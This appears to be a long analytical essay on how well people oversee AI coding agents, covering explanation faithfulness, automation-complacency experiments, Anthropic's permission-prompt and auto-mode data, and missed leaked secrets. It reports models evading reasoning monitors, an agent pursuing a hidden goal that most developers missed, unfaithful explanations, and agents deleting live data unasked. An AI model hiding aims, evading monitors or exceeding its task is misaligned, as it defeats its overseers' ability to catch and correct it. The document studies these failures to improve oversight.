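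That last method works for facts, but the developer can't look up her agent's aim. ReasonDiag, a tool from Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, has the same limit. It checks factual claims against web sources, uses a logic program to test whether each step follows from its premises, and draws the connections between steps. In interviews with 16 people, the researchers found that the tool helped users locate errors and their root causes. But a language model infers the connections from the text, so the diagram shows how the steps connect in the written argument, which may not be how the original model used them.

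### Do explanations help people predict a model?

An explanation that describes a model's workings badly might still be useful if it helps people predict what the model will do next. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. In a second phase, the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. The share of correct predictions rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or 14 more out of 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

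A gain of 14 could easily be due to chance or practice. The rise in confidence is much larger, and an overseer who feels surer without being right more often is worse off, because she will check less. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the new question, but at other times they misled people. One volunteer saw that an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and reasoned that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the model's answer.

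Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, got more encouraging results, though with language models making the predictions instead of people. They studied 18 models on tasks such as deciding from a short description whether a patient had heart disease. A predictor saw the model's answer for one patient and guessed its answer for another who differed in one or two details. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

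gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 80 percent of the time without explanations and 86 percent with them, the explanations remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 percent. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they used reasoning text instead of explanations written for the user.

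Mayne and colleagues classed between 5 and 15 percent of explanations as highly misleading, meaning that every predictor who read them got the answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It chose to drive on and explained that, when the numbers were equal, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle therefore could not have been the whole reason for the first choice, and nobody could have discovered this from the first answer alone.

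Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas, the task in the study most closely related to what a model is trying to achieve. The average gain was 6.0 percent, compared with 42.8 percent for diagnosing diabetes. A model can explain a diagnosis by listing the symptoms it weighed, and a predictor can apply that list to the next patient. But when a model explains a moral choice, it may name a principle that it doesn't apply consistently.

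The gains may also be smaller for people than for language models. When Hong and Roth ran their test with language models as predictors, average accuracy rose by 15 to 32 percentage points, compared with 2 for the volunteers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models could decline to predict and were given many more questions. Still, the gap is a good reason not to use a language model in place of a human overseer when testing explanations.

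Even for language models, the benefit of explanations seems to depend on what needs explaining. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behaviour and mistakes, which overseers most want explained. Explanations from two ordinary Qwen models did not help five predictor models. After the Qwen models had extra training, their explanations helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones less accurate, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

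### Asking the agent why it did something

Suppose a developer finds that her agent has changed the rounding function that payroll uses, and asks it why. The agent writes its reply the same way it wrote the edit, and has no record of its motives to consult. The reply may draw on something that also shaped the edit, or it may be the kind of reason people usually give for such edits. The developer can't tell which from the wording.

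Mayne and colleagues estimated how much a model can add about itself by replacing its explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. Across five families, models' own explanations produced gains of 30 to 36 percent, compared with 28 to 33 percent for the replacements. The models' own explanations did better in every family, which suggests that they contain some self-knowledge. But the replacements were roughly 90 percent as useful, even though they could only be plausible guesses.

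The developer can therefore treat the agent's reply as a guess to test. If the agent says it changed the payroll function only because the invoicing code also uses that function, she can give the agent the same bug in a copy of the code where payroll and invoicing use separate functions. If the agent still edits the payroll code, its explanation was wrong or incomplete.

In *Unreliable narrators*, written for the Canadian AI institute Amii, Fyshe argues that people shouldn't use reasoning text to ensure safety or even rely on it to debug performance problems. This goes too far. If an agent writes that it will make a faulty test pass by adding a cent, the developer has good reason to look at the edit, even if the sentence turns out not to have caused it. Fyshe's warning is much stronger against inferring a harmless aim from harmless reasoning text. Such text is weak evidence, because the agent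 may not have written down the relevant consideration.

### What AI companies said in 2026

AI companies also search reasoning text for signs of trouble, usually with another model as the monitor. This works only if models don't leave revealing thoughts out of the text. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, March 2026) reported that OpenAI had given 13 models simple instructions about their reasoning text, such as to avoid certain words or write only in lowercase. Even the most advanced models could not follow these instructions reliably, which suggested that they would also struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor.

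By September, OpenAI was less reassuring. Its model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use the model's reasoning text, compared with earlier models. In its safety overview, OpenAI acknowledged that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. This finding came largely from tests in which the company told the models to evade the monitors. OpenAI had seen no evidence of models concealing their reasoning inside text on an unrelated subject, and it found Astra less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety and security restrictions. An agent can therefore behave better overall while its reasoning text becomes less useful for finding out why it acts as it does.

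New model designs may leave people with less of a model's reasoning to read. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that runs the same parts of the network several times and so can do more computation between one written word and the next. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps at all.

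The web shop's developer may not have the full text of the model's reasoning anyway. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues point out that chat products often summarise the reasoning or hide parts of it. A summary is one step further removed from whatever produced the edit. Levy and colleagues and Lim and colleagues gave people the full text in their experiments, so their results don't show how well anyone understands a model from a summary.

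### Seeing intentions in machines

People form opinions about an agent's motives even from evidence this weak. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which people who watched simple shapes move interpreted the movements as intentional. It also describes a later theory that people are more likely to see human qualities in something if it reminds them of human behaviour, if they want to predict it but can't, or if they want company. A coding agent writes in fluent English and does unexpected things, so it meets at least the first two conditions.

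The second condition is a problem for an overseer because she looks hardest for a motive when the agent has surprised her, which is when she has the least information. The chess player who decided that Maia was making bad moves on purpose was in this position. As Dennett argued, treating an agent as if it had intentions can still be a good way to predict what it will do. But the overseer would feel that she had understood the agent's motive whether or not her guess was right, so the feeling is not evidence for the guess.

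Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo also cite evidence that when people see an AI system as more of an agent, they feel less in control, even if their actual control is unchanged, and tend to shift responsibility onto it. A developer who thinks of the payroll edit as the agent's decision may feel less bound to check it, although she still answers for the result. The article discusses other people's studies and has no experiment of its own. It deliberately leaves open whether AI systems have intentions, so it can't show how often people's guesses about an agent's aim are right.

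Suspicious overseers may mistake an AI partner's blunder for a deliberate act, and trusting ones may assume that its cooperative text reflects a cooperative aim. In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), more than 100 developers each spent about five hours on a coding task with an agent that had a hidden second goal, and 94 percent of them failed to notice.

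## Experiments on catching an AI partner's errors

Many errors are easier to see than a hidden aim, which is hard to find because the agent's work looks sound. For example, an agent may ask to run a command that deletes the wrong folder, and the developer only has to read the command and refuse. In the checking rule, *d* stood for the fraction of errors she finds, and the invoicing example assumed 80 percent for a careful check and 20 percent for a skim. Researchers can measure *d* by planting errors and counting how many of them people catch. Their results range from about 5 percent to more than 80 percent.

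### Failures in a flight simulator

The classic experiments come from aviation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions. The system missed some, which participants had to catch. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability caught far fewer of these than participants whose system's reliability had gone up and down.

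"Constant" reliability here means that the system's detection rate stayed the same, whether high or low. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, an earlier report from the same group (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 people watched four gauges showing temperature and pressure. Every ten minutes, 16 faults occurred, each pushing a pointer away from its normal position. In the constant condition, the system caught 14 of the 16 for half the participants and 9 for the other half. In the variable condition, it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. When the system missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key.

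In the first ten minutes, the two conditions did not differ significantly. In every later block, people in the variable condition caught significantly more of the faults that the automatic system missed. Their detection rate passed 80 percent after the fourth block, while the rate in the constant condition stayed low. Towards the end, the researchers switched the automatic system off. People in the constant condition then improved, but they still caught fewer faults than people in the variable condition.

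Within the constant condition, how much people neglected the system did not differ significantly between those whose system missed 2 faults in ten minutes and those whose system missed 7. The system missed the same number of faults on average in the constant and variable conditions, 9 in every 20 minutes, so having more faults to find doesn't explain why the variable group did better. The constant group checked the system less but was no better at steering or fuel management.

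Parasuraman and colleagues explain this with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. A person forms a fixed view of a device when she first meets it, and the view hardens if the device keeps behaving the same way. The experiment's design may also have reinforced the habit. When a participant missed a fault, the pointer went back to normal after ten seconds with no indication of what had happened. Someone who looked less therefore saw fewer of the system's failures, which gave her less reason to look. Both conditions lacked this feedback, so its absence can't have started the difference between them, but it could have widened it. A developer who stops reading diffs likewise sees fewer errors and so has less reason to start reading them again.

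The instructions probably lowered detection too. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel because the gauges were automated, although they also warned that the automation wasn't completely reliable. Participants may have neglected the gauges partly because they were following these instructions. But both conditions had the same instructions, so they don't explain why one did so much worse.

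### Competing work, rare errors and trust

In the second of the 1993 experiments, people's only task was to watch the gauges. They caught the failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the system's reliability varied. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies, concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. A developer who uses an agent to free herself for other work is in that situation. If she runs five agents, as the fan-out formula allowed, the other four also compete for her attention whenever she checks one.

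Another experiment in the 1992 report suggests that people take in little of a task they have handed over. The researchers had the software make small mistakes, such as letting a target drift or switching off a pump late. They asked participants which mistakes they had noticed, but only after some blocks, so that people wouldn't start hunting for them. Participants reported 50 percent of the mistakes in steering, 40 percent in watching the gauges and 25 percent in managing fuel, which was the most complicated task to follow. Only six people supervised each task, so the ranking is uncertain.

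Even overseers with nothing else to do may miss errors when errors are very rare. In the simulator, the automatic system missed a fault at least every few minutes, but breast cancer screening finds only three to five cancers in 1,000 cases. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes research showing that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. This could cancel out some of the benefit of a better agent. Suppose an agent makes 10 errors in 100 jobs and its overseer finds 80 percent of them, so 2 get through. If a new version makes only 5 errors but the overseer finds only half, 2.5 get through on average.

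Under the checking rule, it is sensible to trust a reliable agent and check it less. But trust can grow during a run of good answers and still be high when the first bad one arrives. Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that people in his experiments relied more on an AI system over time if it gave them direct answers than if it supported their own thinking. When the system later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made them less able to detect even obvious errors. In other experiments of his, advice from human experts influenced people's decisions more than advice from an algorithm, so people don't defer to machines more than to anyone else.

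Spatola's article is an opinion piece about AI in government. It gives no sample sizes or error rates, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size. The pattern is plausible for coding agents, because a cautious developer gives a new agent easy jobs first and may be in the habit of approving its work by the time she assigns a hard one.

### Poor discrimination or a habit of saying yes

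An overseer can let a dangerous command through for two quite different reasons. She may be unable to tell it from a harmless one, or she may be able to tell but have got used to saying yes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists borrowed from radar research, separates the two. It needs the hit rate *H*, which here is the share of dangerous commands she blocks, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of harmless commands she blocks. From these it calculates

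discrimination = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

leaning towards yes = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50 percent, about 1 for 84 percent and about −1 for 16 percent. A discrimination score of 0 means she blocks dangerous and harmless commands equally often. A positive leaning means she tends to approve when unsure, and a negative one means she tends to block.

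The table shows three invented developers who each block 16 percent of dangerous commands.

| Developer | Dangerous commands blocked | Harmless commands blocked | Discrimination | Leaning towards yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 16% | 16% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Beth | 16% | 2.3% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Carla | 16% | 0.13% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

All three block the same share of the dangerous commands, so that share alone can't show how they differ. Ann refuses commands more or less at random, while Carla is good at spotting danger and refuses only when she is nearly certain. If Carla had no bias toward allowing or refusing, she would block 84 percent of the dangerous commands and 16 percent of the harmless ones. Ann could block more dangerous commands only by refusing more commands of both kinds.

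The flight simulator results include detections but not false alarms, so we can't tell from them which of the two problems people had. Cymek counted both detections and false alarms in two experiments with human partners. In each, about 20 people searched images for rare targets on their own, while 40 worked in pairs, with one person inspecting after the other. In the first experiment, the second person didn't see the first one's marks. The pairs found more targets than people working alone, but they also raised more false alarms. Both increases happen when a mark by either person counts, even if neither person is better at seeing targets than someone working alone.

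In the second experiment, the second inspectors could see their partner's marks. They spent significantly less time searching than the first inspectors, found about as many targets, and raised fewer false alarms. So a person who spends less time on a check isn't necessarily checking badly, because sometimes the first inspection has left her less to do.

### Inspecting after a robot

Two checks are most useful when they fail independently. Cymek gives the example of an inspector who finds 70 percent of faulty parts. If a second, equally good inspector works independently, both will miss 9 percent of faulty parts (0.3 × 0.3), so together they find 91 percent. If the second relies on the first, they will find fewer. Psychologists call one form of this social loafing, or putting less effort into a task when working in a team than when working alone. People loaf because nobody can distinguish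 their contribution, or because a partner seems to have done the work already. Complacency, by contrast, comes from a machine's good record and can occur without any feeling of being in a team.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people put in less effort when they work with a robot. The 42 participants, all students with a background in human factors, searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and bad soldering. Some worked alone. The others were told that a robot arm called Panda had inspected the boards first, and they saw a red mark wherever it had supposedly found a defect. The robot only appeared to take photographs, and the researchers had placed the marks. The images were blurred except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board they uncovered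 and for how long.

Each of four blocks of 80 images contained 24 defects. Panda's marks were perfect in the first three blocks, but it missed five defects in the fourth. People working with Panda found an average of 3.3 of those five, while people working alone found 4.2.

The two groups seemed to work equally hard. Both uncovered around 90 percent of each board, and both sped up from about 19 seconds per image to about 11 by the end. They also rated their effort and sense of responsibility similarly. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working with Panda were looking without seeing, because they kept moving the square over the boards but paid less attention to what it showed. They compare this with a study of airline pilots, most of whom looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but didn't notice that the mode was wrong.

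This fits complacency better than loafing. People who felt that the boards were Panda's job would probably have felt less responsible, searched faster or skipped parts of the board. But the experiment can't separate the two explanations, because everyone who had a partner had one with a perfect record. The researchers would have needed a robot that made mistakes from the start, or a perfect one that people regarded as a tool. People working with Panda may also have been out of practice, or the low-prevalence effect may have made them miss more. By the fourth block, they had not met a single unmarked defect, while people working alone had searched for 72.

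The evidence for the difference is also weak. The reported *p* of 0.029 matches a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The statistical comparison of effort left out the fourth block, where the misses happened, although the averages for that block also looked similar.

Even if the effect is real, Panda's help was worth having. People working alone missed about 20 percent of the defects, or 19 of the 96. The robot marked 91, and if participants kept its correct marks, each pair missed an average of 1.7. Inattention doubled that number, which would have been about 0.8 if participants had searched as well as people working alone. The pairs still missed less than a tenth as many defects as people without Panda.

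There is little other evidence that people loaf when working with machines. Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, in which people filled gift bags with cotton balls either alone or with a human or robot partner. Participants worked equally well in every condition, although those working with the robot tended to say they had tried less hard.

People also inspect the work of software agents without noticing its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work contained silent defects, faults that no error message or crash reveals. Participants ran tests and inspected the output, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed such a defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied a lot between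 tasks. A visible failure could make people look more closely, but not always for long.

The developer at the web shop would not find the agent's change to the payroll function by running invoice tests, however many she ran. But anyone who measured her oversight by counting her tests would rate it highly.

### Calling the agent an employee

If loafing depends on feeling that the work belongs to someone else, describing an agent as a colleague might make people check its work less. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* with managers in human resources and finance. Each manager reviewed five job descriptions or budget documents containing planted errors. The researchers gave all of them the same documents, but told some that an AI tool had produced them, others that an AI employee had, and others that a human employee had. Dunham (2026) reports in *The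 hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that the AI employee was called ALEX-3 and the human Alex, and that managers had 20 minutes for the whole set.

In the full sample, labelling the AI an employee rather than a tool made no significant difference to any of the main results. The effect that made headlines appeared among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts, 23 percent of the 1,261 surveyed. In this group, managers who thought the documents came from an AI employee caught 7 percentage points fewer errors than those who thought they came from an AI tool. Wiles and colleagues also give this as a 16 percent drop, which implies that detection fell from about 44 percent of errors to about 37 percent. Managers also held themselves about 9 points less accountable for the work, and the AI system about 8 points more accountable.

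These managers found fewer errors themselves but asked for an additional review 22 percentage points more often, which implies a rise from about half to almost three-quarters. Leaving the checking to someone else might be harmless if the next reviewer is careful, but that reviewer may assume that someone has already checked the document.

The result should be replicated before anyone relies on it. Head Topics' *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる？*, a Japanese account of a later version of the paper, reports that 857 managers took part and 813 were included in the analysis. If 23 percent of those 813 came from companies with agents on their organization charts, the group in which the label mattered had about 187 people, or about 62 for each label. When a larger sample shows no effect, differences found in a group of that size within it are often due to chance. Companies that list agents on their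 charts also tend to be larger and keener on AI, so something other than the chart may explain why the label mattered there.

Still, this experiment is useful because it held the documents constant and varied only what managers believed about the author, which made no difference for most of them. In the circuit-board experiment, Panda's record and its marks could both have changed how people searched.

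### One dangerous command

The largest experiment on approving an agent's actions comes from Anthropic, which sells the agent tested. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares "auto mode" with people answering permission prompts. In auto mode, a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic gave the results as one reason for making auto mode the default.

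Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous would run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then tested the automated check on the same commands.

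The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The automated check blocked 937, or 89.0 percent, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only 6 that the check allowed. Subtraction gives 137 commands that both blocked and 110 that neither blocked.

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
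| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that if either a person like these testers or the automated check could block a command, the pair would stop 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for the automated check alone. Testers blocked 13.6 percent of all the commands, so if the two checks were independent, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the automated check allowed. They caught only 6, so the commands that the automated check missed apparently tended to be ones that people also missed.

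The company doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only ten, the automated check's 89 percent would depend largely on how it judged those ten, and one or two subtle commands might account for most of the cases that nobody caught.

Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The automated check's rate did not change with session length. The testers' decline looks like complacency, since every earlier prompt had been safe to approve, but tiredness or boredom could have the same effect. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Unless the vendor chose at random when the command would appear, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the quickest to click from the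 start.

Signal detection analysis would help explain the decline, but it requires the share of harmless commands that testers blocked, which Anthropic did not publish. Suppose testers blocked 2.5 percent of harmless commands early on. Their discrimination, or ability to tell harmful commands from harmless ones, would then have been 1.0. If their discrimination was the same after 50 prompts and they were only more willing to approve commands, they would have blocked about 0.4 percent of harmless ones. If they still blocked 2.5 percent, their discrimination would have fallen to about 0.3, which would suggest they had more or less stopped reading the prompts.

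The overall result is ambiguous for the same reason. Anthropic says Claude Code's users reject 3 percent of prompts in general. If testers refused harmless commands at that rate, their discrimination was about 0.8 and they were strongly biased towards approving. Without that bias, they would have blocked about 65 percent of the dangerous commands, but also 35 percent of the harmless ones. People would not tolerate that many refusals for long, so a habit of approving can't have been the whole problem.

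The missing false-alarm rate matters even more for the automated check, because a program that refused everything would have blocked all 1,053 commands. Auto mode clearly doesn't refuse everything. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, found that about 10 percent of its sessions included at least one block, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those blocks were mistakes. In the experiment, the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did, but without false-alarm rates for both on the same harmless commands, we can't tell how much better it was at distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones.

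Anthropic was testing its own product and chose what counted as dangerous, which is a reason to want an independent repeat. But a few doubtful commands could not explain a gap as large as 800 to 6. A more serious concern is that people may behave differently at work. The testers were using a disposable environment that held none of their own code, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. The web shop's developer would lose real invoices and might read more carefully. But she would also have a deadline, other work, and months of prompts that had been safe to approve.

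## Usage records and interviews from working life

Vendors can count what their users click, and interviewers can ask people what they do, but neither directly measures how well people check an agent's work. Nobody knows how many errors people miss at work, unlike in an experiment where researchers plant the errors themselves. Usage records and interviews are still useful because people at work have something of their own to lose, which the testers who approved dangerous commands did not.

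### What Claude Code's users click

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 past sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 past sessions did so in over 40 percent.

The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with about 10 sessions. Anthropic counts a turn from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

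Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, short enough for a user to sit and watch. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat.

The agent also stops itself. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35 percent, was to offer a choice between approaches. An overseer can use these questions to decide where to look, but she may also take the agent's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

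When companies built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were less involved in complex tasks than in simple ones. On the simplest tasks, 87 percent of the agents' tool calls had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on complex tasks. Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so both figures are upper limits. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes it less practical to approve each step.

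### Watching, or no longer looking

Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions as a change of strategy. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. A less reassuring explanation is that people may get tired of prompts and switch them off without watching any more closely than before.

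Anthropic's later figures give some support to the second reading. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93 percent of permission prompts and attributed this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August, Anthropic reported that users approved 97 percent of prompts and that 25 percent of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips them. If the company calculated both approval rates the same way, the refusal rate fell by more than half. People might be paying less attention, or the agent might be proposing better commands.

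By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written at least one rule that let the program run some shell commands without asking. According to Anthropic, 5 percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which in practice is nearly as broad. It is unclear from the wording whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. If they are percentages of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. Some users may not have realised how broad their rules were, since a developer who only wanted to stop the prompts about running her tests could easily allow far more.

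The 97 percent approval rate is very weak evidence of how closely users pay attention, because nearly all prompts are for harmless commands and even a perfect overseer would approve nearly all of them. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who blocks every dangerous command will approve less than a tenth of a percentage point fewer prompts than a user who blocks only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did.

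Users rejected plans much more often, 39 percent of the time. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people examine plans more carefully. That is probably part of the reason, since a plan arrives once, before any work has happened, and is easier to judge than a stream of commands. But plans may also need changing more often than commands do, and rejecting one may just be how a user asks for another draft. People who reject some plans also don't necessarily make the important choices themselves. In a trial described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the agent was randomly assigned an option to favour, and the 50 professional analysts chose that option 86 percent of the time.

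The interruptions are also hard to interpret. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase as slight, and experienced users interrupted only about 9 percent of turns. Only 32 percent of all interruptions were to correct the agent or give it missing technical context. Another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they correct the agent or add context in about 3 turns out of 100.

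A user who sees prompts can stop the agent by refusing one as well as by interrupting. Suppose a new user sees ten prompts in a turn, refuses 3 percent of prompts and interrupts 5 percent of turns. She will step in at least once in about 30 percent of turns (1 − 0.95 × 0.97¹⁰). An experienced user who sees no prompts and interrupts 9 percent of turns steps in less than a third as often. With two prompts in a turn, the new user would step in during about 11 percent of turns, still slightly more than the experienced user. The number of prompts is invented and the 3 percent is an average for all users, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that users can interrupt more often while stepping in less overall.

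Switching off approval prompts probably doesn't explain the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose all sessions had the same number of turns, and users interrupted one fixed share of turns in auto-approved sessions and another in the rest. For the overall rate to rise from 5 to 9 percent as auto-approved sessions went from 20 to 40 percent of all sessions, users would have to interrupt 21 percent of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1 percent in the others. Such a wide gap seems unlikely. Anthropic suggests that interruptions also rise because experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

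The experienced users may also have been different from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the report came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to let it run on their first day. Anthropic would have to follow the same users from their first session to their 750th to find out whether experience changes them.

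The table lists some measurements that would help to separate the two readings.

| Measurement | If users are monitoring | If users have stopped looking |
|---|---|---|
| When they interrupt | Soon after the agent goes wrong | After a long wait, or at moments unrelated to mistakes |
| Harmless test errors planted in their ordinary work | They catch as many as before, or more | They catch fewer as they gain experience |
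| Serious mistakes in finished work of equal difficulty | No more than when they approved each action | More than when they approved each action |

Planting errors would be the most useful of the three measurements, because it directly measures the fraction of errors people find (*d* in the checking rule). The other two require someone to decide what counted as a mistake. Anthropic could use its existing records to compare interruptions in sessions with and without prompts, but this wouldn't measure the quality of the checks.

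Existing records show that people stop approving each action as they gain experience, but not that they monitor the agent instead. Results from Anthropic's own staff don't show this either. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that staff paid less attention, since a better agent would need less help.

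The February records come from a single vendor, and the Claude Code part covers one product that people use overwhelmingly for programming. The vendor can't see a colleague reviewing the code the next day, and for privacy reasons its researchers couldn't read the sessions to check how Claude had classified them. Programmers can also run their code and compare versions before releasing it, while a lawyer or a doctor often has no such quick test. Anthropic therefore expects the move away from approving each action may be slower in other fields or take another form.

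### Automated approval becomes the default

Claude Code originally asked permission for every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the automated check as a research preview for customers on the Team plan. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Large organisations and people who accessed the models in other ways still had to opt in. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans the following week. It also said it would email administrators at large organisations before changing their default.

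In auto mode, the classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks one, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking for manual approval. Auto mode also ignores the very broad permission rules described above, because commands that matched them would otherwise skip the classifier.

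The new default changes the overseer's share of the joint work. She used to approve single commands, at least in principle. Now she usually learns of a command only if the classifier flags it, and she has to remember that everything else ran without her seeing it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant prompts don't keep people safe, but points out that the automated check also missed some of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

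Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

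These are percentages of flagged sessions, and Anthropic didn't say how often its systems flagged each kind of session. If they flagged auto-mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often, auto mode had a higher rate of serious harm across all sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for the riskiest jobs. This choice also complicates the finding that users of auto mode on company plans submitted about 25 percent more finished changes, since the busiest developers may have been the first to switch.

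Anthropic's staff rely on automated checks for most of what their agents do. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion agent decisions the company analysed from that month. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards, and about 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers. At that rate, people saw at most one such case for every 4.5 million decisions.

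Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how well AI companies oversee their agents. The rate of blocked actions is a poor measure on its own, because it would be low if the agents rarely attempted anything harmful, but also if the monitor rarely detected it when they did.

### Leaked passwords in agent-assisted code

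Some software projects leave a more open record. A developer or an agent proposes a change as a pull request, which people and automated tools can review before it becomes part of the project. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) examined 4,022 pull requests generated by coding agents, containing 16,112 file changes. They used a language model and manual analysis to look for "security smells", code patterns that often indicate a security weakness.

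Security problems turned up in 38.9 percent of the pull requests. Most involved outside software that a project depends on. Of the most severe problems, 99.6 percent were passwords or access keys written directly into the code, where anyone who can read the code can use them.

People, rather than agents, introduced 67.6 percent of the genuine leaked secrets. Human and automated review together missed 81.1 percent of the secrets before the changes were merged, so *d* in the checking rule was about 19 percent, close to the 20 percent assumed for a skim in the invoicing example. Developers probably catch more than this, because the data exclude any secret that someone noticed and removed before opening the pull request.

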